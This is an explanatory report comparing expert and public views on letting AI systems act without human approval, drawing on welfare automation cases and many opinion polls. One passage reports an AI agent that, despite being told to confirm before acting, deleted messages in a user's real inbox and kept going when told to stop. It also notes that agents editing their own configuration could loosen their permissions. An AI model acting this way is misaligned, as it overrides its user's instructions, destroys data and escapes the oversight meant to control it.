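# Why experts and the public disagree about giving AI systems the authority to act on their own

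## What is autonomous authority, and who counts as an expert?

Autonomous authority is the power to put a decision into effect without a person approving it first. Governments and companies have begun to give this power to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and to much simpler software, for decisions such as stopping a benefit payment or deleting a file. People who research or build AI often disagree with the public about how risky this is, how much good it does, and which decisions should still need a person's approval. Psychologists have studied similar disagreements over nuclear power and other technologies since the 1970s. Their usual explanation is that the public responds to dread, lack of control and distrust, which technical estimates of harm leave out. It is an open question whether that explanation fits AI, and whether experts judge the risks any better than the public does.

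The matter has become practical for AI because AI agents, systems that plan and take actions through other software, now carry out long tasks with many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes in its guidance on human oversight that people cannot approve every action in such a task. It recommends human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and how reversible the action is, with fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. This approach requires someone to choose which actions still need approval.

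### One refusal, four levels of delegation

Suppose a woman applies for a monthly grant open only to people with no income. Software checks her bank account and wrongly counts a loan from her cousin as income. What happens next depends on the level of delegation, which is how much of the decision the agency has handed over to the software.

Under advice only, the software shows the deposit to an official and recommends refusal. The official reads the file, may call the applicant, and decides. Under action after approval, the software prepares the refusal letter and sends it once the official clicks a button. Under action unless a person objects, the software schedules the refusal for Friday and sends it then unless an official has stopped it. Under action alone, the software's refusal takes effect immediately, and the applicant deals with a person only if she appeals.

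The largest step is from a system that waits for approval to one that acts unless someone objects. If an official is too ill or overworked to review a refusal, it goes ahead under the second system but not the first. Autonomous authority begins when the system can act without her approval, even if she can still intervene.

The cousin's loan is close to a real case. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, worth R370 (about US$23) a month. Regulations from April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases treated the automated decision as final. One income test counted any bank deposit, even if it was a loan or money held for someone else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022. Gaffley attributes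 the fall to the new application process as a whole, so the bank checks may account for only part of it. In January 2025, the High Court declared several of the regulations invalid, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment (Damons, 2026, in *South Africa*).

An agency can also let software make favourable decisions and reserve unfavourable ones for staff. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development took that position on its unemployment benefit in April 2025, according to RNZ's *Ministry of Social Development to use basic AI to regrant benefits* (2025). Software could renew the benefit, but a member of staff would make any decision not to. The ministry has since gone further with some other benefits. Under its *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), which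 took effect on 1 July 2026, software reviews two benefits for people who care for other people's children. It continues the payment if the client confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the client does not reply in time. No official has to approve the suspension, so the software acts alone, and a person steps in if the client challenges it.

Engineers have drawn up ladders like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, then split the work into stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A welfare agency could fully automate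 fetching bank records but leave the decision to an official, so giving the whole system a single level can be somewhat misleading.

The level of autonomy stated in a policy may also overstate the human's role. For example, an official might approve several hundred refusals a day, spending a few seconds on each. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the real level of autonomy is higher than the policy states. The evidence it asks for includes how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Testers can also plant wrong proposals, blocked from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch.

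### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what a system can do, autonomy is how far it runs without a person's involvement, and authority is what its owner allows it to make happen. People conflate the three, probably because more capable systems tend to get more autonomy and authority. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that this link is the developers' choice, since they can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of performance.

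Companies that deploy agents have a practical reason to separate capability from permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at ExxonMobil, rates each agent on one five-step scale for what it can do and on another for what it may do. It compares the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature. An agent's permission level cannot exceed its capability level, and the company may set it much lower after considering the possible damage, whether anyone could undo it and who would answer for it. Unlike a coding agent's change to a source code repository, a command to an industrial chemical process is not easy to reverse.

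The welfare software shows the opposite combination. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes*, a page for New Zealand's benefit clients, describes the automation as rules-based and distinct from generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. The software needs almost no capability to check whether a client has replied by a deadline, but it has considerable authority because it can suspend a household's income. A far more capable model might read a thousand files overnight, unsupervised, and leave recommendations for the morning. It would have high capability and high autonomy, but no authority over any claim.

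Withholding authority from an agent takes more than an instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent still had access to her real inbox, and it began deleting messages and did not stop when she told it to. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, enforces limits in the software. Its agents can read logs freely but must ask before submitting a job. They must also ask before writing to their own configuration files, because such a change could loosen their permissions.

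Suppose the welfare agency fixes the problem with deposits and proves that its software makes fewer wrongful refusals than its officials do. A claimant can believe the proof and still want an official to decide. She may want to explain the loan to a person, or want somebody to be answerable for a mistake. She may also think that a machine should not hold this power over her at all. Objections to the software's errors and to its power both came up when New Zealand's parliament debated its law, as Crimp reported in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*. The Green MP Ricardo Menéndez March cited Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients. Better software would answer that objection, but not his other one, that a machine would have power over people's lives. *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives*, by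 the disability organisation CCS Disability Action, states this second objection in its title.

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) included a version of this case in an experiment in the United Kingdom. In one scenario, the AI program was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, but participants still slightly preferred the public servants. This doesn't prove that they objected in principle, because a participant who doubted the stated accuracy would have answered the same way.

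### Perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptability

Perceived risk is how risky people say something is. It is distinct from a technical estimate of harm, such as the number of wrongful refusals expected per thousand claims. The two can differ even if nobody has miscalculated, because people's ratings also reflect qualities such as dread and unfamiliarity. Perceived benefit is how much good people expect, such as getting a decision in days instead of the weeks officials would take.

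Acceptability is whether people would permit the use, and at which level of delegation. It depends on more than perceived risk. An applicant who cannot pay her rent may think the software is error-prone but accept it anyway, because waiting two months would hurt her more. Her neighbour may think it is nearly harmless but reject it because he sees no point in it.

Researchers measure acceptability and perceived risk with different questions. In their American study, Dong and colleagues told participants how much faster the AI would be (one to six weeks) and how many more eligible people it would turn away (5 to 30 per cent), then asked whether a public servant or the AI should decide. Because participants had been told the risk, their answers measured acceptability. Asking how worried they were about AI in welfare would have measured perceived risk, and the two results are not interchangeable.

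The field's vocabulary makes such swaps easy. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that researchers use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" in overlapping ways. It defines acceptance as willingness to use AI. That definition suits a chatbot but fits a benefit claim poorly, because the agency chooses the software and the result affects the claimant.

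### Which experts, and which public?

In survey research, an AI expert is usually someone who researches or builds AI, though definitions vary by study. The word covers people with different kinds of knowledge. An academic researcher may understand how learning systems generally behave but know nothing about benefit law. A company engineer knows one product well and works for the firm that sells it. Safety specialists study how systems fail or escape control. Professionals in the field where a system is used, such as doctors, judges and welfare caseworkers, know the decision itself. The caseworker is the one likely to guess that the deposit was a loan, but a pollster who recruits only people who research or build AI will miss her.

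These groups can disagree with one another about more than error rates. The disclosure statement for the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) records one dispute. The ministry judged that its strengthened safeguards dealt with the risk. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner supported the safeguards but remained concerned about the general power to automate that came with them. A committee that advises on the design of legislation also raised the risks of such a broad power. In 2025, New Zealand's Law Society had asked Parliament to drop an earlier clause that widened automation. These specialists disagreed largely about who should be able to extend the software's authority, and skill in machine learning gives no one special standing on that question.

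In surveys, "the public" normally means adults sampled from a general population, whether or not they use AI. For the welfare decision, that includes at least two groups with different stakes, people who claim benefits and people who don't. Only about a fifth of Dong and colleagues' representative American sample claimed benefits, so the average answer came mostly from people who would not face the refusal. Claimants were more reluctant to let AI decide. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were, and in the British study they did so even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Most opinion research would miss such a split. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) found that the overwhelming majority of studies set out to measure American adults as a whole.

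The same person can also be an expert on one subject and a member of the public on another. An engineer who builds language models is a layperson about benefit law. A claimant whose payments once stopped by mistake knows something about the harm such errors cause that the engineer has probably never had to learn.

### What people say and what they do

Dreksler and colleagues separate what people think about AI (their knowledge and beliefs) from what they feel and how they act, and warn that someone who supports a use of AI may not intend to use it. In the 189 public opinion studies they examined, 88 per cent of questions concerned knowledge and beliefs, and 7 per cent concerned behaviour.

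Yan's experiment shows that people's decisions can differ greatly from the rules they set beforehand. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which suggests a firm wish to stay in charge. But when the agent asked, they often said yes. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

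A survey would have recorded these people as wanting the AI to act after getting their approval. It did ask them, but this protected them less than the word "ask" suggests. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action one by one without setting rules first. Nobody's real money or inbox was at stake, which may have made everyone more careless, but that cannot easily explain the difference between the groups, since all of them supervised the same simulated day. Some approvals may also have been sincere, because a person can welcome an action she never requested.

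Professionals adjust their supervision too. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched their agents more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. One said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of having it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, found in millions of interactions that experienced users approved fewer individual steps and interrupted more often when something looked wrong. These users had moved from letting the agent act only after approval towards letting it act unless they objected. Experience may not be the cause, because people who dislike leaving an agent alone may give up on it.

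## How far apart are experts and the public on AI?

Much of the evidence comes from one comparison by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that takes no policy positions. Between August and October 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The experts were far more hopeful about what AI would do for them and for the country, but the two groups gave nearly the same answers about control and regulation.

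### Who answered

The adults belong to a standing panel, which Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Pew weights their answers so that the sample matches the adult population on education, party and other traits. It could not do this for the experts, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts. To find experts, its researchers listed people who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. These ranged from NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, to trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. The researchers found 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States, and about 12 per cent of them completed the survey.

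An "AI expert" here is someone who spoke or published at one of these conferences and chose to answer. Two-thirds worked at a college or university, about a fifth worked for a private company, and 40 per cent were students. McClain and colleagues warn that the results represent only the experts who responded.

The experts also differed demographically from the public. Three-quarters were men, half were Asian, and most were under 45. Among the public, men, adults under 30 and Asian Americans were all more likely than average to expect a personal benefit from AI, so these differences may explain some of the gap. They probably don't explain most of it, because even among Asian adults, the most hopeful of these groups, 44 per cent expected to benefit, against 76 per cent of the experts. Young Asian men with postgraduate degrees would be a fairer comparison, and they might be more hopeful than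 Asian adults overall.

### Benefit, jobs and human connection

The table shows the percentage of each group that gave each answer in Pew's survey. "Highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 76 | 24 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| Positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56 | 17 |
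| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
| Fewer jobs in the US over 20 years | 39 | 64 |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25 | 56 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Would like more control over AI in my life | 57 | 55 |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56 | 58 |

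The question about personal benefit produced one of the widest gaps, but both groups may be right because people were answering about themselves. AI may, for example, benefit an AI researcher and harm a cashier. Although 43 per cent of the public expected harm, a third were unsure.

Predictions about the country's jobs allow a better comparison, because both groups are predicting the same thing. Only 5 per cent of the public expected AI to create more jobs overall, against 19 per cent of experts, and another third of the experts expected little difference. But the experts were not more optimistic about every occupation. Sixty-two per cent of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, against 33 per cent of the public. They were also more pessimistic about lawyers, while the public was more pessimistic about teachers and doctors. In both groups, 73 per cent expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

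The answers about truck drivers suggest that some of the gap comes from different beliefs about what AI can do. Half of the experts thought AI could already drive people around better than professional drivers, but only 19 per cent of the public agreed. People who think the technology works will expect it to replace drivers, whether or not they welcome that.

People can also make the same prediction and worry about it to different degrees. The public was much more concerned than the experts about AI weakening the connection between people. Yet when McClain and colleagues asked how AI would affect personal relationships over 20 years, about 43 per cent of experts and 47 per cent of the public expected a negative effect. The questions were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many experts expect some damage without being very troubled by it. They may think the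 damage will be small, or that other benefits will make up for it. Nearly three-quarters of the experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

### Control and regulation

Pew asked people to choose between two statements about their control over AI or answer "not sure". Nearly equal shares of the experts and the public, more than half of each, chose "I'd like more control over how AI is used in my life". The experts were twice as likely to be comfortable with the control they had (38 per cent against 19), while a quarter of the public was unsure. Among people with a definite view, the difference was moderate, with about three-quarters of the public wanting more control, against 60 per cent of the experts.

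Experts and the public agree more about regulation. When Pew asked whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, only 28 per cent of experts and 21 per cent of the public said too far. Most people in both groups also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or in companies to develop it responsibly.

Experts were more pessimistic than the public about AI's effect on elections. Sixty-one per cent of experts expected harm, compared with half of the public, and only about one in ten in either group expected a positive effect. Majorities of both groups also expected AI to harm the news people get. These answers suggest that experts don't simply view everything about AI more favourably than the public does.

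### The American public in 2026

In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. A similar share said this about protecting American workers, as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also reports. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

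"Under human control" could mean that a person approves each decision, or only that somebody can switch the system off. If a poll doesn't define the phrase, people who want either of these will say they support it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", including 38 per cent who were very concerned. A person who thinks the chance is one in a hundred could reasonably be somewhat concerned, so the 73 per cent may include people who think the threat is unlikely. Fifty-three per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, and 34 per cent expected the reverse.

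Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Human misuse was chosen by 52 per cent and autonomous agents by 33 per cent. The question made people choose, so those who didn't pick autonomous agents may still worry about them. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. It also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

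Most Americans also expect AI to cut jobs. In March, seven in ten said so in an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll release, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, CBS News (2026) again found a majority expecting AI to take away American jobs, as its polls had over the previous year.

### Has the gap widened?

The American public became more worried about AI before Pew compared its views with those of experts, and it has not become less worried since. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, to 52 per cent by August 2023, and was almost the same a year later. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026 more adults expected AI to affect them and society negatively than positively. Quinnipiac found that the number of people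 who saw AI doing more harm than good in their daily lives had grown by March 2026 and changed little by September.

The experts' views may have changed as well. Pew surveyed them in 2024, when AI systems were much weaker. Better systems could have made them more hopeful about medicine and productivity, or more worried about losing control. Fortune reports that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models are now calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. This brings them closer to the public on the pace of development. But company leaders are a small and unusual group, and their views can't represent those of a thousand researchers. A pollster would have to ask experts and the public the 2024 questions again to measure any change in the gap between them.

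*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a smaller comparison from 2025. Loakman and Lin recruited participants through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and SurveySwap, a website for finding survey participants. After filtering, the sample included 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) and 212 members of the public. Most participants lived in Europe. Eighty-three per cent of the public thought that AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46 per cent of practitioners. Seventy-seven per cent of the public and 51 per cent of practitioners thought its future effect would be negative.

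The practitioners were again the more hopeful group, but half of them expected a negative effect. Only 15 per cent of Pew's experts expected one for the United States. The difference could come from the year, the countries, how the researchers found their participants, or the answer options. Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", while Loakman and Lin used a five-point scale.

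Everyone in Loakman and Lin's survey chose to take part after seeing an invitation, and nobody knows how many people ignored it. If Reddit users who are angry about AI-generated art were more likely to click than users who don't care, the survey would overstate the public's hostility, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would repeat the error. Loakman and Lin's significance tests show that chance alone would rarely produce such large differences between the groups, but they can't show whether the people who answered were typical of their groups. The two groups may also have been recruited through different channels, so subtracting one figure from the other may not cancel the bias.

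Loakman and Lin's survey is better evidence that the gap exists outside Pew's sample than of its size. It also shows that practitioners with bleak views are not hard to find. Loakman and Lin criticise Pew for relying on members of a survey panel. The criticism is reasonable, because refusals at each stage of recruitment left Pew's public survey with a cumulative response rate of 3 per cent. Weighting can correct for traits such as age and education, but not for everything that makes a person willing to answer surveys. Even so, Pew began with a random sample and can report how many people dropped out.

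The gap between experts and the public may differ in other parts of the world. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. The views of the American experts Pew surveyed might be much closer to those of the Indian public than to those of the American public.

### How wording and timing change the result

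Support for halting AI development varies greatly with how the question is asked. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In September 2026, when Quinnipiac gave people four options on the pace of development, 30 per cent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47 per cent chose to slow down.

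Support for a pause probably did not halve in a year. Someone who prefers a slowdown but would accept a pause can support the pause in the first poll and choose the slowdown in the second. The first figure is closer to the number of people who would accept a pause, and the second to the number who like it best. A campaign group has an obvious reason to publish the first figure, but a government might also need it to judge whether a pause would meet resistance.

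Removing the middle option forces people who think the present pace is about right to pick a side. Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach, to manage potential risks, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. The question also attached a different reason to each option.

A "not sure" option can make two polls look more alike than they are. In February 2026, 63 per cent of adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 per cent. But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of its three answers. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, three-quarters said "too quickly". Either opinion softened over the seven months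 between the polls, or many people who would have told Pew they weren't sure told AP-NORC that the pace was "about right".

Asking people whether they agree with a single statement hides mixed feelings. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63 per cent of American adults agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Someone who is both nervous and excited would also agree. In 2024, Pew let experts and the public say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 38 per cent of each group did.

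Journalists can blur the difference between what people think the government has done and what they fear it will do. RealClearPolling reports Pew's finding on regulation as 58 per cent saying that the government had not gone far enough, but Pew had asked what people feared the government would do. In 2024, a person could have thought the existing rules adequate and still feared that future ones would be too weak. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did ask about the past, asking whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount.

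News also affects poll answers, though its effect is hard to separate from that of question wording. Quinnipiac ran its September poll after warnings about rogue AI agents. In a YouGov (2026) poll around the start of June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the later AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", but only about half of Republicans did. President Trump had spoken against a slowdown by then, which may have made the question more partisan. But the two pollsters used different samples and wordings, so some of the change may not be real.

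People may picture different things when they hear the word "AI". Pew's 2024 survey of the public described AI as technology that learns human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) gave creating text, creating images and "making decisions" as examples. One respondent may picture a phone that sorts photographs, and another a computer that refuses loans. Experts and the public probably picture different things too. In Pew's survey, 79 per cent of experts thought that Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, while 27 per cent of the public said that they themselves did.

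### Few polls ask about authority

Most of these questions are about AI in general, so they are weak evidence of which decisions people would let AI make. A person can expect AI to harm the job market and still be happy to let it approve her tax refund.

Pew's closest question to autonomous authority in 2024 was whether AI would ever reach a point where people "would trust it to make important decisions" for them. Fifty-one per cent of experts said yes, compared with 13 per cent of the public, and 63 per cent of the public said no. The question didn't define an important decision, and because it said "ever", experts could have been imagining a system decades away. Someone who answered yes might also still want to approve the decision before it took effect.

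McClain and colleagues also asked whether today's AI would do better or worse than people in particular jobs. Experts were much more confident than the public in AI's ability to drive and to decide who gets a loan. The two groups were closer on parole and hiring. On parole, 48 per cent of experts and 49 per cent of the public thought AI would do worse than the people who decide now, and on hiring, 55 per cent of experts and 51 per cent of the public thought so. The questions were about how well AI would perform, not whether people would let it have the final say.

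Pew has since asked Americans what role AI should play in various activities, and 60 per cent said that it should play none in decisions about how to govern the country. In a conversation with Pew's Eileen Yam, the podcast host Rob Wiblin was unsure whether people objected to AI even assisting officials or only to AI making the final decision. A government could not tell from that answer whether the public had rejected AI that only gives advice as well as AI that acts on its own.

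## Which decisions will people let an AI system make?

Few polls let people choose between degrees of control. An exception is a Censuswide survey of 2,000 British adults, which Cawley (2026) reported for the technology site TechRadar in *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI*. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, also reported the figures in *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026), which means "84 per cent of Britons aren't ready to give AI agents significant control".

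Thirty-four per cent would give an agent no control over their lives. Twenty-seven per cent preferred an agent that prepares an action and waits for their approval. Another 23 per cent would let it do routine tasks alone but wanted to approve the more important steps. These three groups make up the 84 per cent.

That total doesn't separate people who would let an agent act without prior approval from people who wouldn't. Someone who lets an agent handle routine tasks alone has already given it autonomous authority, though only over small things. On that reading, 61 per cent refused autonomous authority altogether and nearly a quarter granted a little. The remaining 16 per cent presumably went further or weren't sure.

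Older people were the most reluctant. Among those aged 55 and over, 47 per cent would give an agent no control, while a fifth of people aged 25 to 34 were comfortable giving it a lot. Fear of catastrophe can't account for all the refusals. Only 19 per cent of the sample called AI a threat to humanity, and at least another 15 per cent refused all control without holding that view.

Fourteen per cent of respondents feared that using AI could make it harder to stay out of legal trouble, as did 21 per cent of 18- to 24-year-olds. Jonathan Armstrong, a partner at the law firm Punter Southall, said that in most cases the user would be responsible for what the AI did, even if the result surprised them. According to TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’*, many people would blame the agent's designer instead. InternetUA doesn't say who paid for the poll, which would be useful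 to know because a company that sells agents and a firm that sells legal advice about them would want to emphasise different findings.

In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 72 per cent of British adults said they would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. The wording may explain why this is higher than Censuswide's 61 per cent. "Act on my behalf" could mean declining a meeting or selling a house. Either answer would misrepresent someone who would let AI do only the first, whereas Censuswide offered a "routine tasks" option.

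### Handing over money

People draw a similar line with their finances. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports a poll by the research company Attest. Despite the large majority in the title, few respondents would let an AI assistant move their savings or trade investments, so the "financial tasks" evidently include many that don't involve moving money.

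Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, commissioned a larger survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* shows that people were less willing to use AI the more autonomy it had. Only 13 per cent would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, and 70 per cent would not. Among people already using AI to manage their money, 72 per cent had it summarise or explain information, but only 14 per cent, or about 2 per cent of everyone surveyed, gave it continuing access to their data, accounts or software.

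The FCA also divided regular AI users by whether they trusted AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them. Of the trusting users, 51 per cent said they were likely to use an autonomous AI tool for their finances, against 21 per cent of the others. The trusting users were also more likely to think they could complain through some official route if AI advice went wrong (39 per cent against 18). No formal route exists for a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT. Some of the trusting users' willingness may therefore depend on a protection they don't have, and it could shrink if they found out.

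### Workers and AI experts rate the same tasks

None of these polls put its questions to AI experts as well. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Stanford University, where Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, collected ratings of 844 work tasks between January and May 2025. All were tasks that people do on computers, such as a credit analyst working out how risky a loan would be. The 1,500 workers, from 104 occupations, rated tasks from their own jobs. Fifty-two AI experts, all with experience of researching or building agents, rated the same tasks. Both groups used a five-level scale of human involvement:

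1. The agent does the whole task alone.
2. The agent needs a little human input to do its best work.
3. The person and the agent are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone.
4. The agent needs human input to complete the task.
5. The agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts on 47.5 per cent of tasks, and the two groups chose the same level on 26.9 per cent. The experts chose the higher level on the remaining quarter or so.

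Shao and colleagues treat this as a gap between the level of involvement workers want and the level the technology requires. The wording of the question makes that hard to accept as it stands. Workers rated how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and the experts used the same scale. A credit analyst who took the question literally was making a technical judgement, just as the expert was. She may have chosen a higher level because she knows about files that don't fit the usual pattern, or because she hadn't seen what recent agents can do. Her preferences may also have influenced her answer, since she likes her job and wants to keep it. We can't tell from the ratings which of these reasons applied.

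Another question measured workers' wishes more cleanly by asking how much they would want an AI to do a task for them if it could do it completely. On 46.1 per cent of tasks, the average answer was above the midpoint of the scale, and the most common reason for wanting this was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or tasks where they feared for their jobs. Their wishes correlated only weakly with what the experts thought AI could do (0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match). In the arts, design and media, workers were positive about automating just 17.1 per cent of tasks. One was happy for AI to make the workflow less tedious but ruled out "content creation".

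When workers talked about how they imagined using AI, 28 per cent voiced fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45 per cent doubted that the AI would be accurate or capable enough, 23 per cent feared being replaced, and 16 per cent said that it lacked human qualities. Better agents could in principle remove the doubts about performance, but the other two complaints might get worse as agents improve.

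The experts' ratings aren't a fixed standard for judging the workers' ratings either, because the experts agreed with one another only moderately (0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and were rating the agents of early 2025. They judged that 16 of the 104 occupations, including computer programmer, proofreader and travel agent, consisted mainly of tasks an AI agent could do alone. They would probably choose lower levels of human involvement for many tasks today, but this study can't show whether workers would do the same.

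The scale also measures who does the work, not who makes the final decision. An agent could assess a loan application alone, and the bank could still require the credit analyst's signature before lending any money.

### Settling a dispute with a landlord

One might expect people to refuse AI most firmly in court. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, gave 488 German adults a short story about a tenant and a landlord who both use generative AI to learn their rights. When they can't agree, they go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the benefits of each use outweighed the risks.

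On average, respondents rated the balance of risk and benefit almost the same for mediation (3.28) and legal advice (3.29), with both slightly on the side of the benefits. The European Union's AI Act classifies mediation as a high-risk use but does not classify legal advice as one.

The study by Kieslich and colleagues does not establish that Germans are ready for AI judges. The researchers deliberately left the story open-ended, and they define AI mediation as producing anything from a suggestion to a binding decision. So one respondent may have pictured a proposal that the tenant could refuse, and another an eviction order. A rent dispute is also less serious than a criminal trial. An earlier German survey of 71 uses of AI, which Kieslich and colleagues cite, found that people considered "deciding on legal cases" risky and of little benefit to society, and the phrase may well have made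 them think of prison sentences.

The sample may also have been somewhat unusual. Of the 858 people who began the survey, 259 didn't finish it. Respondents had to write out their reasons several times, so people with little to say about AI had good cause to quit.

In their written answers, respondents named errors by the AI more often than any other risk, for both mediation and advice. The lack of a human element, such as empathy, came second for mediation. For advice it came third, after worries about the AI's data and its knowledge of the law. The main benefits respondents saw in AI mediation were saving time and money, while fewer hoped for more neutral decisions. Some would accept the AI only under supervision, and one wanted lawyers "sitting in the background".

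People who thought AI systems made fair and trustworthy recommendations were more favourable to both uses. People who said they knew more about AI, and people who used it more often, were not detectably more or less favourable. Together, the factors that Kieslich and colleagues tested, including age and politics, explained only about 11 per cent of the variation between people.

People in England and Wales were hopeful about legal AI but still wanted to control what it did. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* describes a survey of 1,000 adults in which 70 per cent expected AI to make legal services easier to use and 64 per cent expected it to make them more affordable. But they would not give up certain protections, including informed consent before any consequential action and some human oversight at all times. Under these conditions,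 an AI could draft a letter to a landlord but might have to ask before sending it.

In late 2024, the research organisation NatCen surveyed a randomly recruited panel of British adults and found that 31 per cent preferred humans to make and explain decisions. Far more, 72 per cent, told YouGov that they wouldn't trust AI to act without approval. The two results are compatible, because a person can be content for an AI to work out the answer as long as somebody approves it. Many of NatCen's respondents also wanted humans to remain accountable for decisions made with AI, especially in justice and welfare.

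### Using force

Of the studies on this question, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) separates delegation from stakes most cleanly. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five European Union countries how far they supported six military uses of AI. Three involved lethal force and three did not. In each set, one AI supported a human decision, one worked with a human on the decision, and one acted autonomously. This makes it possible to compare support for the same level of delegation when lives are at stake and when they aren't.

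Public support was lower for lethal uses of AI than for non-lethal ones, and it fell as the AI became more autonomous. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People made fewer distinctions among the other uses. Jungherr and colleagues call public opinion "conditionally permissive".

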